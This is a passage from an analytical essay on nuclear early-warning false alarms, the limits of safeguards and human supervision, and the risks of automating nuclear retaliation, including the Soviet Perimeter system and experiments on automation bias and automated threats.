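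NORAD later replaced the routine line-test message that the chip had corrupted. The old message had the format of an attack report, filled in with zeros, so one wrong digit turned it into a report of an attack. The new one reported only the state of the line. NORAD also added error-checking codes, a display of its outgoing messages, and an alarm that would sound whenever a real attack report went out.

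Some doubt remained about the chip. Brown wrote to Carter in July that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

GAO, Congress's auditor, judged in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 had been preventable. It thought real objects, such as falling rocket bodies, could cause false reports again, because nobody can build a system that covers every exception. Four years later, GAO testified that NORAD had dealt with the known causes but that the false events "have not stopped".

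### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, September 1983

In the Soviet case, satellites raised the alarm but ground radars showed no missiles. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the computer reported one American missile and then four more. The report came at a tense time. The United States was about to deploy new Pershing II missiles in Europe, as Forden and colleagues note, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds as rocket flames.

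Petrov decided that the alarm was false, mainly because five missiles were too few for a real attack. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the satellite system. In both cases he used knowledge that the computer did not have, about how a war might start and how reliable the computer was. He made his decision some minutes before the ground radars, a separate check, could have picked up real missiles. The radars then showed nothing unusual.

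Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) reports that Petrov took no action on the alarm and that investigators later examined his conduct. Petrov believed they wanted a scapegoat for equipment that the Soviet Union had rushed into service. He was eventually reprimanded for errors in the logbook.

Many accounts treat Petrov's judgement as decisive. Peace Magazine calls the incident "all but disastrous" and Petrov an unsung hero. Sceptics reply that his report was only an early step towards a launch. Petrov could not fire anything himself. If he had reported the alarm as a real attack, senior officers and then the political leadership would have had to believe him, and the radars would soon have shown no incoming missiles.

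The disagreement is about whether Soviet leaders would have waited for radar data before deciding whether to launch. If they would have, a wrong report from Petrov would probably have done little more than frighten them for a few minutes. If they were ready to launch on satellite data alone, his decision may have been the last good chance to stop the alarm. If Soviet timings resembled those in Blair's American timetable, the leaders could have waited for the radars and still had some time left.

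Some evidence suggests that the Soviet leadership was nervous. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes a secret 1990 review by a presidential advisory board on intelligence, which concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger" in 1983. Frightened leaders are more likely to believe an alarm, but this does not establish that they would have fired without waiting for radar confirmation. Petrov very probably reduced the risk of war that night, but nobody knows whether the risk he removed was one in two or one in a thousand.

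### A research rocket, January 1995

Chatham House compares Petrov's case with the Norwegian rocket incident to examine how the security environment affects nuclear decisions. Relations between Russia and the West were much better in January 1995 than in 1983, but the rocket alarm, unlike Petrov's, reached the president.

On 25 January, Norwegian scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from the Andøya range. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) describes it as a joint project with the United States. The scientists had told thirty countries, including Russia, about the launch, according to a history by the US military's European Command (EUCOM). CR4, an engineering blog, says the news never reached the crew of the Russian radar at Olenegorsk. The radar was working properly and the rocket was real, but the crew misidentified it.

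Aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase with which he could order a nuclear strike. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* calls this the only known activation of such a briefcase in response to a possible attack. Russian doctrine reportedly gave him ten minutes from detection to decide. He conferred with his advisers and concluded that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It fell into the sea near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch.

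Accounts conflict on how far the armed forces reacted. EUCOM's history reports that submarine commanders received orders to prepare for retaliation. CR4 quotes the briefcase's chief designer, Nikolai Devyanin, as saying that the command system was in "combat mode" by the time Yeltsin heard of the rocket. It also quotes General Vladimir Dvorkin as denying that Russia took even the first steps towards retaliation. Devyanin and Dvorkin may disagree less than it seems, because a command network can switch to combat mode before any missile unit prepares to fire. The order to the submarines is harder to reconcile with Dvorkin's account.

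It is also unclear how much a second sensor helped. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* lists four incidents of this kind. In one, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight for missiles. In the other three, it credits warning satellites that detected no massive attack. CR4 notes that observers disagree about whether Russia's satellites gave Yeltsin this evidence in 1995. The rocket's track was enough to show that it was not an attack, but only after the radar had followed it for some minutes. If the notice of the launch had reached the radar crew, there would probably have been no alarm.

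### What would an automated response have done?

If a machine had controlled the response in each case, the outcome would have depended on its rule. A machine that responded to the first warning would have acted on all five false alarms, usually before anyone had looked at other evidence. Strategic Air Command came close to following this rule with its bombers in June 1980.

A more cautious machine might respond only if two kinds of sensor, read separately, both indicated an attack. It could also check whether the apparent attack looked like one an enemy might really launch.

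| Case | What other sensors showed | What people added | If the rule requires two kinds of sensor | If the rule requires a plausible attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | No other kind in service | Recognised the Moon | Cannot be applied | Probably responds |
| Test data, 1979 | Nothing | Compared the display with direct sensor data | Holds back, if it reads the sensors directly | Responds |
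| Faulty chip, 1980 | Nothing | Made the same comparison and saw that the numbers made no sense | Holds back, if it reads the sensors directly | Holds back |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Nothing on the ground radars | Doubted the satellites and so small an attack | Holds back | Holds back |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Disputed | Followed the track and conferred | Uncertain, because the rocket was real | Holds back once the track is clear |

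These false alarms support the case for automation more than the usual accounts suggest. In *False Missile Alerts* (1980), Defense Secretary Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" would catch every false alert. But in 1979 and 1980, the strongest evidence those humans had was that the sensors had detected nothing. A program could have checked the alerts against the sensor data in seconds. It also wouldn't have sent up the Pacific Command aircraft after NORAD had ruled out an attack, unless someone had programmed it to.

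The two-sensor rule works only if the machine reads the sensors directly. In November 1979 the false data entered NORAD's own computer system, so a program that relied on NORAD's combined picture would have received data showing a coherent attack. The plausibility rule would also have failed, because the test was designed to simulate a realistic Soviet attack. The plausibility rule would have worked in 1983, but only by ignoring small attacks, including real ones.

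These rules also benefit from hindsight. It is easy now to write a rule that handles moonrise, sunlight on clouds and a lost letter from Norway. Neither the designers nor the officers of the time had foreseen these events, but the officers could telephone someone or decide that the procedure did not fit what they were seeing.

Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) recounts a false alarm on 3 October 1979, when one of three West Coast radars reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Under the procedures, the Pentagon's duty officer should have started a conference call that included Brown and Brzezinski. He held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. A machine following the written procedure would have made the call. That would have been a far smaller mistake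 than a launch, but it would have passed a false alarm to people with very little time to examine it.

### How near did these cases come to war?

The 1995 alarm over a Norwegian rocket left the fewest steps before a launch, because it reached a head of state with the means to order a strike. The American alarms stopped at a conference one level below the president, and Petrov's 1983 alarm seems to have stopped at or near his bunker. But the number of remaining steps matters less if frightened people would have taken them quickly, and by that standard 1983 looks more dangerous than 1995.

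Hart and Goldwater flatly denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June 1980. They argued that the people in the system had judged the data correctly and that many further decisions stood between starting bomber engines and attacking anyone. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings*, relies on their report to reject the claim that such alarms nearly led to war. GAO said the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", which is a fair claim and much weaker than saying they nearly caused a war. After the November alarm, Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter of a "tremendous danger". The administration replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser on Soviet policy, complained of complacency in Washington and thought Brezhnev had reason to worry.

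Hart and Goldwater's confidence is persuasive for the case they examined, where no sensor had detected anything and no crisis was under way, but less so as a general verdict. Sagan argues, in the Archive's summary, that officers might have launched bombers or done worse if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the false data, or if relations had been more tense. Such a coincidence was plausible. In March 1980, between the two American alarms, Soviet test launches led Strategic Air Command to change its readiness and set the president's airborne command post rolling. Odom records that the resulting conference lasted only five minutes, until it was clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka. If the chip had failed during those minutes, the sensors would have shown real missiles alongside the false data.

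Hart and Goldwater also raised the opposite worry, which gets less attention. They noticed some confusion at the command posts after the officers dismissed the data, and asked whether those officers could have recognised a real attack that came just after a burst of false data.

The extreme claims about the 1995 rocket alarm look weakest. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* contrasts an American writer's statement that a global nuclear war "almost started by mistake" with the view of Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, that people have seriously exaggerated the danger. Yeltsin had minutes to decide, which is alarming, but the rocket was flying away from Russia, and most accounts agree that the Russians understood this quickly.

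### What can safe endings show?

None of the five alarms ended in a launch, but five is a very small sample. If each had carried a one-in-five chance of leading to war, all five would still have ended safely about a third of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record rules out only a risk above about 45% per alarm. Including the hundreds of lesser conferences in NORAD's counts would lower that figure a lot. But most of those alarms never came near a decision to launch, so they are weak evidence about the risk from an alarm that convinces a president.

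The five alarms are also not a representative sample. They are famous because they were frightening and because someone disclosed them. The public did not learn of the 28 May 1980 alarm for three decades, and Brown had advised Carter to pursue the repairs "with a minimum of publicity". The true number of serious false alarms is therefore probably higher than the public record suggests, particularly on the Soviet side. Retelling biases the record in the other direction, because stories about a lone officer saving the world tend to become more dramatic. Anyone able to study the record also lives in a world where the alarms ended safely, so researchers would find safe endings even if the risk had been high.

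The details of each case are better evidence than the tally. An alarm that an officer dismisses in one minute, with several other checks still unused, is more reassuring than one that lasts until a president has opened his nuclear briefcase. So Brown had reason to take some comfort from November 1979, when the direct sensor feeds exposed the error almost at once, as they were meant to. Luck also helped. Wright points out that relations between Washington and Moscow were fairly calm at the time, which made people sceptical from the start. In a crisis, people would not have that reason for scepticism.

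The five false alarms had different causes, and repairing one did nothing to prevent the next. Near misses like these are much better evidence of how often false alarms happen and how they start than of how likely the last check is to fail. The most useful evidence about the last check would come from alarms that sounded when people already expected an attack. According to the Archive, there were false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some involving NORAD, and for many years almost nobody knew of them.

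## Do added safeguards and human supervisors prevent accidents?

Much of what is known about false warnings in the Cuban missile crisis comes from Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which draws on formerly classified archives. In one case, on 25 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made it sound the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots were already moving when an officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, and stopped them.

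Sagan used cases like this to test two theories of accidents, which disagree about how much better safeguards can achieve.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Charles Perrow, a sociologist, developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes interactive complexity as the potential for parts of a system to affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. At Volk Field, for example, a fence alarm in another state could launch nuclear-armed aircraft. The paper describes a system as tightly coupled when a change in one part rapidly affects others. Fighters on alert at Volk Field had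 to take off within minutes, which left little time to ask what had set off the alarm.

Perrow concluded that societies should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic. He doubted that more safeguards would help, because each one adds parts that can interact. Engineers had added zirconium to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety, but in 1966 a piece of it broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Software safeguards can also introduce errors. Rautenbach (2022), in *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command*, cites a typical rate of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code even after rigorous testing. At that rate, a million-line program to filter out false alarms would contain 100 to 500 errors.

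High reliability theory is more optimistic. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, developed it by studying how air traffic control and aircraft carriers had so few disasters despite the danger of the work. The reasons they found included leaders who prioritised safety, backup equipment and people, constant training, and learning from near misses. *High reliability organizations* (2019) adds that the people closest to a danger need the authority to respond to it. On this view, independent sensors, well-drilled crews and honest investigations could make serious errors in a warning system very rare.

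Dulac and colleagues criticise both theories. They think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, when engineers can also simplify a system or remove the hazard. They also object that the organisations the Berkeley group studied were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake, and a carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. Officers checking a doubtful missile warning cannot delay the missiles, so a good record in air traffic control is weak evidence about the safety of launch on warning.

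### Sagan's test

The absence of an accidental nuclear war does not show whether safeguards prevent accidents, since even Perrow's theory allows for long periods without a disaster. Sagan therefore examined how safeguards had performed in near misses. US nuclear forces should have been a favourable case for high reliability theory, because they had money, backup systems, disciplined crews and leaders who badly wanted to avoid an accident. He still found a series of dangerous incidents. His conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, gives three reasons: redundant devices in a complex organisation often share a hidden weakness, tight coupling makes one failure quickly cause others, and people protecting their own interests limit what the organisation learns.

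A bomber accident in 1968 shows how a safeguard against false alarms could itself have caused a false alarm. Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 circling near the warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the base went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it or its communications had merely failed. On 21 January, a fire broke out on board and the bomber crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the aircraft had hit the base, the radar and the crew assigned to check on it would have gone silent together, as they might have in a Soviet attack.

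*Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan's conclusion that the military had performed "with less success than we knew" but better than anyone should have expected. He blamed the inherent limits of organisations rather than incompetence.

La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that his group had described how some unusual organisations kept failures rare, and had never claimed that good management could rule them out. He also saw the two approaches as complementary. His defence of the research seems fair, but if the theory does not predict that well-run nuclear forces will avoid disaster, governments cannot cite it as a reason to trust those forces.

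The bigger difficulty with Sagan's test is that supporters of either theory can claim a near miss as evidence. The wiring at Volk Field failed, but an officer close to the danger acted in time, which is what high reliability theory recommends. Sagan's reading still seems better here, because nobody had planned for an officer to intervene by car, and it would be unwise to count on that next time. The distinction isn't clean, though, since armed forces train officers partly to improvise. Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, similarly argued that defences can cause a catastrophic breakdown, while people's timely adjustments to unexpected events help keep a system safe.

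### How redundancy can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US government to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure, and described three ways redundancy can backfire.

One problem with added safeguards is common-cause failure. An added guard may be the insider who helps the thieves, and a second warning program trained on the same data as the first may repeat its mistakes. The earlier arithmetic on two sensors showed how quickly a shared weakness reduces the value of confirmation.

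People may also leave a check to someone else. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) describes two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq in 1994 who were supposed to identify a pair of helicopters independently. The second pilot could not see them clearly and said only that there were two. Each pilot assumed that the other had properly identified them. They shot down both helicopters, which were American Black Hawks, and all 26 people on board died.

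The third danger is that people take more risks once a system seems safer. Suppose new software removes 90% of false missile alarms, but leaders trust the remaining alarms more and become ten times as likely to launch in response to each one. The risk of a mistaken launch would be the same as before. Leaders might also feel safe enough to adopt launch on warning when they would otherwise have waited.

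The evidence for these effects is mixed. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that an argument is coherent, but not how often the problem occurs in practice. *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, by Bunn, added further ways that more guards might do harm, with some evidence from US power plants. Bunn still thought these arguments show only that the number of guards should be chosen carefully, and that adding guards could bring a substantial benefit.

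Bunn's conclusion seems right for warning systems too. Comparing the display with separate sensor data exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. But Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy and add-on protection among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They prefer to remove the hazard itself, as NORAD did when it replaced its line-test message after June 1980.

### What automation leaves people to do

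Another common safeguard is a person who watches the machine and takes over if it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, explained the trouble with this arrangement in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to program and leave the rest to the operator, including dealing with events that nobody foresaw.

Taking over from an automated system is harder than running the whole process by hand used to be. Skills fade without practice, and an operator who has not been running the process may have to work out its current state just when it is behaving strangely. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can watch a display on which little happens for only about half an hour before their attention slips. An automatic alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. If the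 computer decides faster than a person can, or uses more information, the supervisor cannot check its reasoning as it goes and can only judge whether the result looks plausible.

"Ironies of Automation" by Bainbridge argues that the most reliable automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. Nuclear warning is an extreme case, since no officer has ever handled a real missile attack. Officers can practise only on simulated attacks, and simulated attack data can itself cause a false alarm, as it did in November 1979.

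Rautenbach's case for automating more of this work is that assessing warning data is taxing and boring, and tired people make mistakes that a machine would not. He is probably right about the routine cases, but automating them would make Bainbridge's problem worse. In 1983, NORAD held 3,549 missile display conferences, including the routine ones. If software had settled 95% of them, officers would have had a twentieth of the practice and been left with about 177 conferences, presumably the most confusing ones.

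### Too much trust and too little

A supervisor can fail by trusting the machine too much. This automation bias leads people to act on bad advice (errors of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (errors of omission). *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors when the machine had been consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People can therefore become less likely to catch a system's remaining mistakes as it improves.

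Frequent false alarms make people less likely to respond, an effect often called alarm fatigue. In a laboratory experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If a quarter of alarms are real and people respond to a random quarter of them, they miss three-quarters of the real emergencies, even when responding would have had few downsides.

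People can also override a machine that is right. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a threat, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew overrode it under extreme stress. Critics have also blamed the way Aegis displayed its data, so this account may overstate how well the system performed.

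### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use advice in a simple military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to view a partly hidden aircraft.

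In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change it. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and participants learned whether this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random. The remaining rounds had no advice and served as a control.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Participants also deferred to human advisers, and they changed their answers more often for an extensively trained human than for an extensively trained AI.

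The curve shows how much people relied on the AI, not how biased they were, because it includes people who changed a wrong answer to a right one. Participants had answered only 53% of the practice rounds correctly, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to follow an adviser with extensive training.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

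| Measure | Comparable public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all the rounds analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Predicted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all the rounds analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, and the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. Cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive training as for one still in testing, while comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. These results are encouraging evidence that training helps, but not proof, because the cadets were volunteers and took the survey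 three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar.

The last row of the table probably overstates how often people reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues counted anyone who did not switch after correct advice as rejecting it. They write that they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they seem to have kept nearly all rounds with AI advice. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 44% of them, which would give about 519 rounds with advice, and the analysis contains 516. It therefore seems to include many people who were already right and had nothing to change. The rates for following wrong advice may also be too low, because someone who had already chosen the wrong answer could not be misled.

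The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, and identifying aircraft in a survey is very different from deciding whether a country is under attack.

### Is a person in the loop enough?

Warning officers passed on none of NORAD's 255 conferences on possible threats in 1983, and only 0.6% from 1977 to 1983. If they had accepted false alarms at the cadets' rate of about 8%, they would have passed on about 20 in 1983. So trained officers can filter out false alarms much better than the experiments suggest.

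But those officers had advantages that a person in the loop may lack. They had a few minutes, could look at sensor data that had not passed through the faulty computer, and could telephone other command posts. An officer also needs permission to disagree with the machine. Kahn and colleagues warn that standard procedures may tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, which will cause mistakes even if nobody has automation bias. The controller in June 1980 was in a similar position, because he or she had to alert the bombers on any indication of attack.

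Human supervisors are therefore not a sufficient safeguard on their own. How much they help depends on the information and time they have, and a rule that only requires their approval doesn't guarantee enough of either.

Competition for speed could also weaken a check that works well at first. Rautenbach describes workshops in 2020 at which participants doubted that a state would launch a pre-emptive nuclear attack on an algorithm's forecast alone. They expected leaders to wait for tangible evidence, such as a detection by early-warning sensors. He is less confident that leaders would wait, partly because they may be impatient in a crisis and come to trust the machine. His best argument is that a state would want such a forecast in order to act before the sensors detect anything, so waiting for them would defeat the forecast's purpose.

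## Why might a state automate nuclear retaliation?

A state might automate nuclear retaliation because it expects to lose its leaders and communications in the first minutes of a war. Even well-trained officers might then have nobody left to give them an order. An enemy who noticed this might think a first strike could succeed. One solution is a fail-deadly system, which sends the order to retaliate once the leaders are gone.

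Such a system could also make false alarms less dangerous. Under the threshold rule described earlier, a leader who expects more harm from holding fire during a real attack needs weaker evidence to justify a launch. A leader who believes that holding fire now means never retaliating will expect that harm to be very large. If guaranteed retaliation cut the harm from holding fire to one ninety-ninth of the harm from a mistaken launch, the leader should wait even when warnings from two independent sensors raise the probability of an attack to 96%.

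Soviet officials feared a US first strike, judging by the interviews in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, said in 1992 that he had firmly believed the United States was willing and able to strike first. Viktor Surikov, who had spent 30 years building and testing missiles, told Hines in 1993 that the leaders who really understood Soviet forces doubted those forces could absorb an attack and still respond effectively. He said these leaders preferred to strike first and saw launch on warning as a less attractive fallback.

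Surikov had doubts about the missiles as well as the communications. Even a guaranteed order to retaliate is useless if too few missiles survive to receive it.

### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system informally known as Dead Hand. West Hawaii Today (2012) calls it "partially automatic" and reports that it went on combat duty in 1985. Much of the public account comes from Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on it and later talked to the journalist Nicholas Thompson. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes Thompson's description of the central steps. The whole sequence seems to run as follows.

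1. Leaders switch the system on in a crisis. It is normally off.
2. Sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, such as radiation, ground shock and a jump in air pressure.
3. If they find one, the system checks whether it still has a link to the General Staff's war room.
4. If the link works and some time passes without further signs of attack, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system assumes that someone able to order retaliation is alive, and shuts down.
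5. If the link is dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker.
6. If the people there decide to launch, they fire small command rockets, which fly across the country and send launch orders to the remaining missiles.

Witnesses disagree about the fifth step. Korobushin described a system already in place that would launch every remaining missile with "no need for anyone to push a button". Surikov said that his team had designed such a trigger and that two of his superiors had approved it. But he said that Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and that it "was never realized". Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said that the Soviet leadership had considered an automatic trigger and found it too dangerous.

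Most likely, the command rockets and the bunker crew went into service without the fully automatic trigger. The dates are consistent with this, since Akhromeyev made his decision after September 1984, shortly before Perimeter went on duty, according to the interviewer's note. But both interview records are summaries from notes rather than transcripts, and Korobushin should have known, given his post.

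Perimeter's present condition is even less certain. Thompson told ABC News in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that it was still in place but on lower alert. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it still worked, and in 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, alluded to it in an online argument with President Trump. These statements do not establish how automatic the system is now.

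The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, although a system the enemy doesn't know about cannot deter an attack. When Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey hoped "to God the Soviets were more sensible than that". Perimeter may have served mainly to reassure the Soviet leadership. Yarynich told Thompson, in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, that it removed "unique responsibility" from politicians and the military. A leader who doubted a warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true.

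### Threats that leave something to chance

A state might also automate its weapons to win a confrontation. A threat of nuclear attack against a country that can strike back is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's solution, the "threat that leaves something to chance". Schelling imagined two climbers tied together. One cannot credibly threaten to jump, but he can move closer to the edge, where he might slip, and the other may give in to stop him.

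Schelling also discussed the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. An automated launch system could give up a choice in the same way, since it would fire when the enemy crossed a set line. It could also create a risk of accident, as Schelling's climber does, because it might fire by mistake.

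A small calculation shows how these two effects differ. Let D be the harm that a nuclear strike would do to the threatened state, and C the cost of giving in. If the state thinks a strike has probability p if it defies the threat and a if it complies, it should give in when

(p − a) × D > C

If a strike would be 50 times as bad as giving in, a threatened state has reason to comply when doing so lowers the chance of a strike by just over two percentage points. Even a small risk can therefore coerce. But a machine that might fire whatever the threatened state does raises the chance of a strike equally whether or not that state complies, so complying reduces the risk by no more than it would without the machine.

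### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three experiments, with hypotheses they had registered in advance. Participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied him, and said whether they would support defying him.

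They then read a version in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. In the non-automated version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the automated version, an AI system would launch if Russia's early-warning sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence had confirmed that this system was on.

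The first study told participants outright that Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second dropped those sentences, which made the two versions more alike, and the third kept the milder wording. Members of the public each saw one explicit threat, while members of Parliament (MPs) saw both in random order.

| Effect of automating the explicit threat | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
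|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (0.56 points) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change (1.6 points) |

Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first study, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35% to 56% when Putin made an explicit threat, and support for defying him fell from 54% to 45%. MPs' views shifted in the same direction, though usually by less. Explicit threats also had a drawback for Russia, because they increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament.

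The effect of automation is harder to interpret. In theory, automating a threat makes people more willing to give in because they find the threat more believable. The public in the second study found it more believable but were not significantly more willing to give in, while the MPs were more willing to give in without finding it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when facing a machine that nobody can bargain with, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. These explanations are plausible but the study didn't test them. The MPs' result is also fragile, since the difference was only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale, with a p-value of about 0.04 on what appears to be a one-sided test.

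The first study also fits poorly with the calculation above. Automation raised the perceived chance of a strike after defiance by about 12 points, and the perceived chance of a mistaken strike without any defiance by slightly more. Automation therefore didn't increase the safety gained by complying, yet participants became more reluctant to defy Putin, with 20% strongly opposed to defying him when retaliation was automated and 10.9% when it wasn't. They may have reacted to the general danger, or assumed that Russia would switch the machine off once it had won.

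These experiments provide little evidence about Perimeter, because in their hypothetical scenario Putin's machine starts a nuclear war in response to conventional weapons. They do suggest that some leaders could be tempted to automate a threat. The temptation might be weaker in practice, because a real opponent would struggle to confirm that the machine was on.

### An American dead hand

In 2019 the American experts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed a dead hand for the United States in an essay for War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave much less time to respond to a first strike, and that such a strike might destroy US command and communications before an order went out. They wrote that the country "may need to develop something that might seem unfathomable", an automated response system based on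 AI.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) discussed the American proposal alongside the Soviet system, Perimeter, and the fear that taking people out of the decision could cause an accidental war. It quoted Tom Nichols of the US Naval War College, who had written in 2014 that the Soviet high command was "just that crazy". Nichols was criticizing the Soviet system, five years before the American proposal.

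Even people who favour more AI in nuclear forces have rejected automated launch. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, argued in 2021 that AI could help with many nuclear tasks but that accountable humans must decide whether to use the weapons. Other critics expect that an automated system would fail or that enemies would hack it. In war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, many players who could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command network did so, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. An automated launch system would be an even more valuable target.

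Lowther and McGiffin are right that submarines would probably survive a first strike but their crews might never receive an order. A president can address this without a machine by authorizing commanders to launch if they lose contact, and presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did delegate launch authority in some circumstances. A commander might use this authority wrongly, but could at least doubt the evidence. More robust communications would address the loss of contact more directly.

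### What a false alarm would do

Shrinking warning times are an argument for a machine that acts on satellite or radar data, because speed doesn't help a machine that waits for explosions. Whether the machine acts on warning data or waits for explosions matters more for false alarms than whether it uses AI.

Under the invented figures used earlier, a satellite produces five serious false alarms a year. A machine that launched on satellite data alone would have about a one-in-three chance of starting a war by mistake during a month of crisis. Requiring an independent radar to agree would cut that chance to about 0.4%, but it would still be about 19% if the radar repeated half of the satellite's false alarms.

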